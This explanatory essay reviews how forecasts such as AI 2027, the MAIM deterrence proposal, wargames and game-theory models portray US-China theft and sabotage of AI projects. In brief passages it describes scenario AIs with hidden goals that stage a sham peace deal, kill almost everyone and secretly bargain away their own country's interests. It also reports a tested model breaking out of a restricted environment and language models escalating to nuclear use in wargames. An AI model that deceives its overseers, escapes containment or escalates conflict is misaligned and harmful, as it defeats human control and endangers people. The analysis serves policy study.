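# How scenario forecasts and wargames depict sabotage between leading AI powers

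## What sabotage means here, and what scenarios and games can show

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and a growing number of forecasts, games and policy papers describe what each might do to the other as AI becomes far more capable. In many of these works, one government steals from the other's AI projects, hacks them or bombs them. Two levels of AI are central to these stories. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence far exceeds them. Many of the works assume that the first country to have superintelligence could dominate the rest, which would give a government that was behind a reason to interfere with the leader.

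### Theft, cyberattack and kinetic strike

An AI project depends on different kinds of assets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without having trained it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ideas and methods that make training or running AI more efficient, and a researcher can take some of them away in their head. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. An enemy can damage a data centre but can't copy it over a network.

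Sabotage is an act by one state to slow, damage or disable another's AI project, by cyber or physical means. Theft is also hostile, but it leaves the victim's project running, so the two need separate names.

In a typical theft, an intruder or a bribed employee copies the weights of an unreleased model to a server abroad. The company still has its model and may not notice the theft for months. In a covert cyberattack, an intruder corrupts a training run so that the model comes out worse than it should and the engineers suspect their own code. In an open cyberattack, a government knocks a data centre offline without trying to hide its role, and perhaps announces the attack as a warning. A kinetic strike is a physical attack, such as a missile fired at a data centre or its power supply.

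*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same distinction between covert sabotage, open cyberattack and kinetic attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of sabotage that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or the AI chip supply chain.

A covert cyberattack may do as much damage as an open one, but the two differ in attribution, meaning whether the victim can identify the attacker with enough confidence to act. Attribution affects the risk of escalation, a move by either side to a more severe or wider form of conflict, because a government that cannot identify its attacker has nobody to retaliate against. But an untraceable attack makes a poor warning, and some writers want sabotage to serve as one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each power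 holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to disable the project.

Theft and sabotage also change the race differently. A project's lead is the number of months its trailing rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. Say an American project reaches some milestone in January and a Chinese one is on course to reach it in August, a lead of seven months. If Chinese agents steal the weights in January, the lead shrinks to almost nothing overnight, provided China has the chips to run the model. But the American project carries on to its next model on schedule, and the stolen one ages. (Stolen methods probably keep their value longer, since the thief can apply them to models of its own.)

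Now suppose the agents steal nothing and instead wreck a training run the previous autumn, setting the Americans back three months. The American project then reaches the milestone in April. The delay gained, meaning the extra time the rival needs because of the attack, is three months. The American lead falls from seven months to four, but the Chinese project is no further along. A leader can also use sabotage to hold a rival back, whereas theft offers less to the side that already has the better model.

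### Why a few months might matter

In late 2026 the United States leads China in AI, probably by less than a year. Every model at the frontier of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months in that time, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months and the American advantage in compute at about sevenfold. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the compute advantage at ninefold. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. An index can only rank models that outsiders know about, so the actual gap would be different if either side had a highly capable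 secret model.

A seven-month lead, modest in most industries, might matter much more once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Forecasters describe this speedup with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of five, seven months of work produces what would otherwise take 35 months, so two projects seven months apart on the calendar could be almost three years apart in capability.

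Parrack argues that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel, and can also put more AI workers into its economy and, if needed, its military. If that is right, a delay of a few months could matter far more when research speeds up than it would today. The lead may not be permanent, though. The trailing project gets the same help from AI some months later, and if progress then levels off for everyone, the gap in capability closes again. How high the multiplier goes and how long it stays there are among the forecasts' biggest disagreements.

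### What a scenario or a game is evidence of

No one has observed two governments approaching superintelligence, so writers on the subject have to study invented situations. They do this in several ways, and readers should trust the results in different ways.

A written scenario describes one possible future, in which the writers choose every step. The best-known example is AI 2027, which follows an American AI company and its Chinese rival. The writers have to say who acts, with what means and in what order, so a reader who disagrees can point to the exact step that seems wrong. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, recommend scenarios for planning against futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80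 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance of happening as written.

Authors may also choose scenarios to support a policy. Anthropic, an American AI company, published two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies hold a commanding lead because policymakers acted to tighten controls on compute and to disrupt Chinese labs' efforts to learn from American models' outputs. In the other, China competes near the frontier. The scenarios describe the outcomes the company wants and fears, but give readers no way to tell how likely either is.

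Free-play games and crisis exercises are both tabletop exercises, structured discussions in which people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. In a free-play game, teams play governments and companies and choose their own moves over several turns, while a facilitator decides what happens. A crisis exercise for officials is usually more constrained, with the organisers presenting an invented emergency and asking the players what they would advise. The great advantage of tabletop exercises over written scenarios is that a rival team can try a move nobody in the room had planned for, whereas an author cannot easily surprise himself.

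Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, value wargames for showing how and why players decide as well as what they decide, so they treat the debrief as essential. A good exercise might show that the officials who would order a cyberattack and those who would have to explain it to allies understand its purpose differently. It cannot establish probabilities, and War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* tells decision-makers to use another method if they want a number. The historical record supports that advice. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, found significant errors in a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, though he still calls such games invaluable.

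A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog warns that designers can push a game toward the outcome they want, deliberately or through bias, by fixing the planning assumptions or giving some variables too much weight. The players' briefing can also influence the outcome. In a US-China crisis game described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the president gave players three priorities, in order: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to a carrier strike group, and avoid an escalating crisis. Midway through, the organisers told every team that its new AI-enabled weapon had not performed as intended. If most teams in such a game show restraint, some of that restraint comes from the instructions they were given.

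A game that begins with fighting already under way also can't show whether the players would have chosen to start it. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can’t Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, says that simulated combat around the island gives useful insight into military problems but is inadequate for studying deterrence and how to manage escalation.

Facilitators have even more influence where players may try anything. If a team orders the theft of a rival's model weights, the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether the theft succeeds, whether the victim notices and how many months of progress the weights are worth. Those rulings reflect the facilitator's opinion of computer security, and players learn from them which moves are worthwhile. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators push the story in particular directions in Intelligence Rising, a game about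 a race to advanced AI. Its three facilitators also helped to design the game and write the paper on it.

They also recruited their players largely by word of mouth, in circles already interested in AI risk. That probably matters for sabotage in particular, because a player already convinced that superintelligence will decide everything has a stronger reason to order an attack than a finance minister who thinks of AI as one industry among several.

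Players in a game also face no real consequences for their mistakes, even if they bomb a data centre. League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong "bias toward action" that runs contrary to reality. Panda and Reddie mention, only as an anecdote, that players in wargames overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Both remarks suggest that games will produce too many attacks, though it is hard to say by how much. If different groups playing under different rules keep choosing the same move, that is fair evidence that the move is an obvious option, but weak evidence of how often a government would choose it.

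A formal game-theory model has no human players. It specifies what each side can do and what each outcome is worth, then is solved for the stable combinations of choices, where neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and it calculates how large the losses must be before pausing is the better choice.

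The strength and the weakness of the method are both easy to see in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case a state that strikes first wins a prize V with probability p, suffers a disaster D if the strike fails, and pays a cost I for acting. A state that waits survives, which counts as zero. Striking breaks even when

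pV − (1 − p)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

The threat of worse retaliation deters by raising the prize needed to break even. With p at one half and I at 10, raising D from 100 to 1,000 lifts the break-even prize from 120 to 1,020.

For the AGI race, the paper assumes that the first state to succeed dominates the other completely, and that if the leader loses control of its AI, the state that waited suffers the same disaster. Waiting therefore makes a state no safer. The harm from a disaster, D, counts equally against racing and waiting, so it drops out of the comparison, and no disaster is bad enough to deter either state. The algebra shows exactly what follows from these assumptions, which a story or an exercise cannot do, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold. If the slower state can retaliate, for instance through sabotage, the fear of loss affects the decision again.

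### Wargames played by AI models

Researchers have recently used AI language models as wargame players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model declared an intention and separately chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

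Results like these depend heavily on the set-up. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5.2 all three times when there was no deadline and lost all three times when there was one. League and Dawson ran a smaller experiment with two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after the experimenters gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered.

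Their suspicion about objectives also applies to games about AI, and perhaps to human players. If a team is told that it wins by reaching superintelligence first, some of its sabotage may come from the scoring. Giving players a menu of actions raises a similar worry. In an earlier experiment described by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, models chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 27 that included cyberattacks and nuclear launches, so they were offered the option to attack every turn.

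Panda and Reddie raise a more basic objection, arguing that games between models yield data about models and hardly any about the people who would run a real crisis. The models learned strategy from public writing, which contains many threats and shows of resolve, much less about backing down, and rarely officials' private doubts. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times measures its bias very precisely but does not correct it. In their Napoleonic games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the board, which looks more like repeating history than planning strategy.

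The method is appealing because an experimenter can change one rule, hold everything else fixed and play hundreds of games in hours, far more than any group of officials would agree to play. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would use open-ended games of this sort only to stress-test the AI systems themselves, and would keep the games out of policy and crisis planning until someone produces a safety case that outsiders can audit. One of his concerns is that when a language model also acts as referee, its wording determines what is true in the simulated world and can introduce escalation.

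League and Dawson accept most of the criticism but still favour running the games, because they expect human leaders to make decisions with the help of AI advisers. If a president's staff ask a model whether to disable a foreign data centre, how the model behaves in wargames will be some evidence of what the president might do.

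## AI 2027: theft and cyberattacks in a race that continues

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of the AI race, China steals an American model, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries keep racing. *AI 2027* follows two invented companies month by month, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. They drew on trends in computing, comments from experts and their own tabletop exercises.

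The authors don't expect events to follow the plot step by step. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they wrote what they thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as when AI takes over AI research and how far the government gets involved. They also had to choose specific details, many of which they knew were individually unlikely.

### The theft of Agent-2

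In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. To catch up, China's leader begins merging the country's AI research into one effort under DeepCent and founds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Researchers will eventually live and work there beside a vast new data centre. More than 80 percent of China's new AI chips go to the zone.

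Chinese intelligence takes algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain all the time. The weights are much harder to get, because they fill a multi-terabyte file on a closely guarded server. Chinese hackers think they can steal them with help from spies, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So Chinese leaders have to choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be out of reach by then.

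In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2 by January 2027. The model triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain keeps it for internal use. Chinese spies and hackers wait until February, then copy the weights in under two hours with an insider's help. An older AI model that monitors the company's network traffic detects an unusual transfer. OpenBrain tells the White House, and officials can see right away that a state was responsible. Russia also tries to steal the model but starts too late.

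Within about a month of the theft, Agent-2 has helped DeepCent's engineers use their chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. By August the Chinese project is only two months behind OpenBrain, but it's moving at half the speed, mainly because it has less compute. AI help makes DeepCent's research ten times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster, and new American export restrictions will probably widen that difference. If OpenBrain keeps racing, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

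### Retaliation, and the strikes nobody orders

The President retaliates for the theft by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By then China has 40 percent of its AI compute in the zone, where it has cut the outside network connections and split the staff into groups that know only their own part of the work. Both countries also move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

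The American attacks fail because China had moved chips from private companies to one more secure site the year before. If the chips had stayed with the companies and their ordinary security, the same attacks might have done much more harm, though they would have had no single target.

OpenBrain takes the cruder precaution of closing many of the fast network connections out of its data centres. The next model, Agent-3, is about ten terabytes, so copying it over the remaining connections would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are confident that they would detect a bigger operation in advance. In August, the last Chinese spy is caught through wiretaps on employees.

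In August, both governments also start planning more drastic measures. The White House prepares to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct industry for national defence, to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors if America's lead is in danger. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, the doves suggest another theft, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80 percent of America's AI chips. China also raises arms control with American diplomats but makes no progress.

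In October a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. Researchers have found signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In the web edition of AI 2027, the less worried researchers and executives argue that slowing down would give up the lead unless the government could negotiate a last-minute treaty or sabotage the Chinese project, which would probably take kinetic strikes. Both options seem extreme and unlikely at the time. These characters turn out to be right about sabotage, since American cyberattacks slow DeepCent but never stop it, and the President never orders a strike.

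### How the two endings treat the rival

The story splits at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the members vote six to four to keep using Agent-4. China's leader fears that the Americans could use advanced AI to topple his government and that he could lose control of China's own AI, so he offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

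Both countries then build up huge stocks of new weapons. In 2029 their AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their models with a single jointly designed one. The deal is a sham, because the AIs on both sides have hidden goals of their own, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone. China never uses force against the American project, even when China is clearly losing.

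In the slowdown ending, the vote is six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model whose reasoning its researchers can follow. It loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability. To protect OpenBrain, the President shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells it most of their compute, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. China considers going to war to force a mutual slowdown but does not, and the cyberwar reaches a deadlock.

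The deadlock is over by February 2028, with OpenBrain ahead again and American attacks slowing DeepCent by 40 percent. The President decides to race for outright victory, betting that China won't go to war, or that he can make a deal before a war turns nuclear. A treaty in the summer averts the danger of war, but DeepCent's AI has secretly bargained away China's interests in the negotiations. Around 2030, a bloodless coup aided by the AIs removes the Communist Party from power.

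The losing side considers force in both endings but never uses it, and AIs do most of the work on the treaty that ends the contest. Many readers will find this restraint hard to believe, especially over Taiwan. AI 2027's summary does not treat it as certain, and lists war as one of three ways the race can end, along with a deal and effective surrender. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but found it very hard to make the geopolitics realistic.

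### The security forecast

The numbers behind the theft and the cyberwar come from a supplement by Romeo Dean, a computer science student who worked on the project part-time. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, starts from a five-level scale devised by the research institute RAND, which grades security by the attacker it can withstand:

- Level 1 stops an amateur with up to $1,000.
- Level 2 stops a professional hacker with up to $10,000.
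- Level 3 stops a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee, with up to $1 million.
- Level 4 stops a standard operation by a state's intelligence service, with about 100 people and up to $10 million.
- Level 5 stops a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years to work.

Dean then grades weights and secrets separately. For weights, a project reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it needs a 95 percent chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of research information from the past month.

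Ten kilobytes is a few pages of text. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company have fairly broad access to such information and could probably reproduce it from memory. That makes secrets much harder to protect. He puts the difference in bandwidth at about a million to one, but his figures (one kilobyte against two terabytes a month) give a ratio of about two billion to one.

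Dean forecasts that OpenBrain will protect its weights at security Level 2 in December 2025, Level 3 a year later, Level 4 in August 2027 and Level 5 in December 2027. Its secrets are still at Level 3 in August 2027. DeepCent starts with almost no security, but by April 2027 the isolated zone has raised protection of its weights to Level 4, while OpenBrain's are at Level 3. Dean also guesses that in December 2026, about 20 of the 2,000 OpenBrain employees with access to important secrets are leaking them to China.

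Several of these estimates rely on polls at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach Level 5 without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive. In a smaller poll in January 2025, respondents gave roughly even odds that China would have a spy or a coerced employee among 200 top researchers on an American government project, and about 32 percent odds of the reverse. They were about evenly split on whether Washington would notice a theft of weights within a month. People who attend an AI security workshop in Berkeley are probably more worried about theft than most security specialists, but 21 of 27 is still a large majority, and it makes the theft one of the better-supported events in the scenario.

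### Hacking horizon and the slowdown table

To forecast sabotage, Dean measures an AI's hacking ability by its hacking horizon, the length of time T such that the AI can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people time T. An AI with a five-hour horizon, for instance, can solve half of the tasks that would take such a team five hours.

Dean estimated the horizon from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions that each took the fastest human team between two minutes and 25 hours. Real jobs are harder, because competition organisers choose problems they know people can solve, whereas a team attacking a real target might try about five approaches before one works. Dean therefore divided the human times by five, so an AI that solves every Cybench problem, including the 25-hour one, has a horizon of five hours. He expected OpenBrain's best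 model to reach that horizon in December 2026.

The benchmark is no use beyond that point, so Dean extrapolates by assuming that hacking ability rises along with the progress multiplier. This puts OpenBrain's horizon at 200,000 hours by December 2027, or about 100 years of full-time work for the team of five. The steepest part of the sabotage forecast depends on this assumption.

The measure of sabotage is the share of the rival's progress multiplier that the attacks take away. If s is the slowdown, then

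multiplier with attacks = (1 − s) × multiplier without attacks.

The table combines Dean's forecasts of hacking ability and slowdown. The third row is OpenBrain's horizon divided by DeepCent's.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
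| American hacking advantage | 4.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
| US attacks slow DeepCent by | under 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

In December 2027 DeepCent's multiplier is 200. If the American attacks slowed it by 40 percent, it would have been about 333 without them. OpenBrain's is 1,000 and would have been about 1,053. The multiplier covers only improvements in algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as about half of AI progress, so a percentage slowdown in the multiplier doesn't translate directly into months of delay.

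Dean's worked example doesn't match his table. In a footnote, Chinese attacks in August 2027 reduce the American multiplier from 27.78 to 25, a slowdown of 10 percent. The table gives 3 percent for Chinese attacks in that month, which would mean a multiplier of about 25.8 without them. Ten percent is the August figure for American attacks on DeepCent, so he may have mixed up the two directions. The slip doesn't affect the plot, but anyone who uses the footnote to judge how much China could slow the United States would get more than three times the effect given in the table.

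The slowdowns are Dean's judgement, with some support from the January 2025 poll. He asked roughly ten security specialists to imagine a cyberwar in which the United States and China are sabotaging each other's AI projects and China's AI has a hacking horizon of one day. They estimated how long the American AI's horizon would have to be for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. Their combined answer was 23.2 days, or roughly a 23-fold advantage. Dean treats a month gained in three as a slowdown of about 33 percent.

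By that standard, the American advantage is far too small for most of 2027. It is only fourfold in August but 50-fold in December, when the slowdown reaches 40 percent. The poll and the table therefore agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence. Only about ten people answered, so one or two of them could have changed the result substantially. They were also considering a Chinese AI with a horizon of one day. In December 2027 DeepCent's AI has a horizon of 4,000 hours, about two years of work for the team of five, and AIs of that quality would be defending the Chinese project as well as attacking the American one. Nobody asked the specialists whether a 23-fold advantage would still be enough at that level.

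The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because it is about four in both December 2025 and August 2027, yet the slowdown is under 1 percent on the first date and 10 percent on the second. Effort explains part of the difference, since Dean has both countries tampering with each other's training data on a small scale in 2026 and attacking much harder after the theft. They try to stay hidden at first, because a lasting bug can disrupt the other project for weeks or months, but they care less about being caught as relations worsen. The small attacks of 2026 don't appear in the main story, where American sabotage of DeepCent begins as retaliation for the theft.

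### Why the authors expect defence to win

Dean tentatively expects that during 2028 both countries will be approaching a limit that favours defence. AI agents that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, who can then repair them. The main text of *AI 2027* cites an older theoretical paper in support. The intuition is that a piece of software has a finite number of flaws, so a defender with enough skilled labour, which AI could supply, could find nearly all of them before anyone exploits them.

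The argument is plausible for software, but a data centre also needs chips, people and power from outside. In the slowdown ending, these are the Americans' best remaining routes into the isolated zone, and patching code won't close them.

Sabotage also takes a long time to show up in the scenario's figures. In the slowdown ending, American sabotage slows DeepCent by about 25 percent in December 2027, during the supposed deadlock, and by 40 percent two months later, after OpenBrain's models have pulled ahead and can run hundreds of thousands of agents against the zone. The effect is still rising steeply when the table ends.

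AI 2027 arrives at 25 percent, even though the two countries' AIs are about equally capable in that month, because it counts precautions as well as damage. DeepCent has to test its training data many times in case someone has tampered with it, and that takes time even if nobody has. OpenBrain is slowed too, but less, since it has more compute and doesn't keep everything at one site. The 33 percent in the poll, for which the specialists wanted a 23-fold advantage, was a change in the lead, which depends on the difference between the two slowdowns.

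The threat of sabotage could therefore keep slowing a project long after almost all attacks had stopped working, because the defender would still lose time to its own precautions.

### Is the story on schedule?

By late 2026 the authors had checked their forecast against events several times. In February the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote that post, raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. A later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives a range of 70 to 90 percent.

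In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI 2027 co-author Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later review estimates that the milestone would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the story's pace.

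AI 2027 places the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, 22 months after the scenario's publication. If events moved at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the theft would fall around September 2027. As of December 2026, it is too early to refute this prediction, but the conditions that lead up to the theft can be checked.

#### Hacking ability

AI hacking has kept pace with the scenario and may be ahead of it. In February the AI Futures Project judged that AI already helped human hackers a great deal, but that it was unclear how well it could hack alone. Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the original timelines forecast, summarises Anthropic's tests. On its own, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including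 some that had gone unnoticed for well over a decade. When researchers told it to try to break out of a restricted computer environment, it did so and emailed one of them.

Anthropic reported that these skills had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which is also how Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in the story. It gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, so that they could fix their software. The head of its testing team expected competitors to have similar capabilities within six to 18 months. Anthropic itself launched a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

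Mythos Preview's ability to find mistakes in published software supports the story's depiction of AI systems as capable hackers. It is much weaker evidence about whether an American attack could slow a Chinese project by 40 percent, because the attackers would have to damage a secret, isolated project whose staff are expecting them.

In early December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes joint statements by US agencies and by eight technology companies, both urging a rapid move to newer cryptography. He argues that discoveries like this could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead. The discoveries also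 suggest that a measure like hacking horizon, which Dean built from competition problems, may miss the advances that matter most in a cyberwar.

#### Theft, distillation and lab security

Real cases of Chinese companies or individuals taking American AI technology have so far resembled the story's background espionage more than its major theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese technology firms. Dean considers this kind of theft, of secrets by an insider, the hardest to prevent.

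Distillation is more common and needs no break-in. A company sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, though its allegation is specific.

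Distillation hardly features in the plot of AI 2027, and Dean's security levels don't measure it. Even if a company is at Level 5, a rival can train a model on the outputs of its public product. But distillation only works on models the rival can query. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so China has to steal the weights or do without. If companies hold back more of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, distillation becomes less useful and theft more attractive.

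By this point in the story, OpenBrain has reached security Level 3, which protects it against theft by criminals and insiders but not by states. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expresses doubt that the real companies have reached that level, because Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against their own AI agents. It adds that security may be better for the model weights alone.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. He concludes that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. That seems fair, since an intelligence service is a much stronger attacker than a startup. But a state might not be able to steal several terabytes of weights as easily, because it would have to get them past people and programs that are watching for large transfers.

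#### China, and the other American labs

AI 2027's biggest miss concerns China. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the story's "China Wakes Up" chapter has not yet happened. As far as the authors can tell, China's government hasn't merged the country's AI companies or made a great push for compute. FutureSearch had already noticed China's absence in April and taken it as a reason to expect China to play a smaller role in what follows.

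Other parts of the chapter have held up better. The authors still consider a Chinese share of about 12 percent of AI compute reasonable and a six-month gap basically right. One index puts the gap at only four months, but they doubt it because, with a gap that short, China should have had a match for Mythos Preview by then, and it apparently didn't.

In the story, the isolated zone blunts the American retaliation in 2027. Without a merger into one national project, Chinese AI companies would probably have much weaker defences against a cyberattack than DeepCent does, though an attacker would have to hit several of them to slow the country as a whole. China could still build such a site later, but in the story it starts in mid-2026, and researchers are already moving in by early 2027.

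OpenBrain's dominance hasn't come true either. The story puts the company's American competitors three to nine months behind, whereas the AI Futures Project put the gap between the top companies in early 2026 at no more than two months. The group's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), takes this into account by giving OpenBrain two American rivals only one month behind.

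Because the leading American companies are only a month or two apart, theft gets easier and sabotage gets harder. A thief can target the company with the weakest security and still get work only a month or two behind the leader's. Crippling the leader would set back American progress only until the next company caught up a month or two later, so China would have to disable several projects at about the same time to cause a longer delay.

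## The threat of sabotage as a deterrent, and the case against it

In AI 2027, the two governments attack each other's projects and keep racing. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), came out a month earlier and predicts that the prospect of such attacks will stop either side from trying to win. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The three call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

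The paper forecasts that the standoff will hold because each power can see a rival's bid for dominance coming and disable it, and it proposes that governments accept the standoff and make it safer. It treats MAIM as already the default, while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter public statement of the idea, predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

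### Why a rival would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government behind in the AI race has a reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because success would endanger that government whether or not the rival kept control. If the rival kept control, it could develop new weapons far faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. If it lost control, the AI itself would threaten everybody.

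*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure a rival such as Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research entirely by themselves rather than helping people do it. They think the first country to achieve this could leap far ahead of its rivals, but might also lose control because people would hardly be supervising the work.

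MAIM threatens to break an AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM's threat to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and conclude that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A government has less reason to start a project it expects sabotage to ruin, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

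### From spying to missiles

The paper's sequence of measures begins with espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out where a rival's project is, how far along it is and what it depends on. Deterrence works only if they learn enough, early enough, to tell a bid for dominance from a company's attempt to build a better product.

The next option is covert sabotage of the rival's training by insiders or hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the malware that secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. For it to work, the attacker needs lasting access and the victim must not find the fault quickly. A hidden attack is a poor warning, so it can deter governments only if they already believe that rivals sabotage projects like theirs.

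If covert methods fail, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The attack has to work when a leader orders it, and the damage has to last. A commenter on Hendrycks's forum post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* doubted both, arguing that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks. The commenter also expected defenders to use AI to block any new attacks that AI made possible. Cutting the power for two weeks might still warn a government to stop, but it wouldn't halt a determined project.

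Kinetic strikes are the next step, although the paper describes them as probably unnecessary. The attacker would need weapons that could reach enough of the important sites and a leader willing to fire on a nuclear power's territory. That leader would also need some reason to think the victim would stop its project instead of firing back. According to the paper, states in dire circumstances would threaten targets unrelated to AI or move towards wider hostilities.

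MAIM depends on at least one kind of attack that would do enough damage and also seem safe enough to order. A leader might order a covert cyberattack fairly readily but couldn't count on it to stop a project. Missiles would be more certain to do damage, but the leader might never dare to use them.

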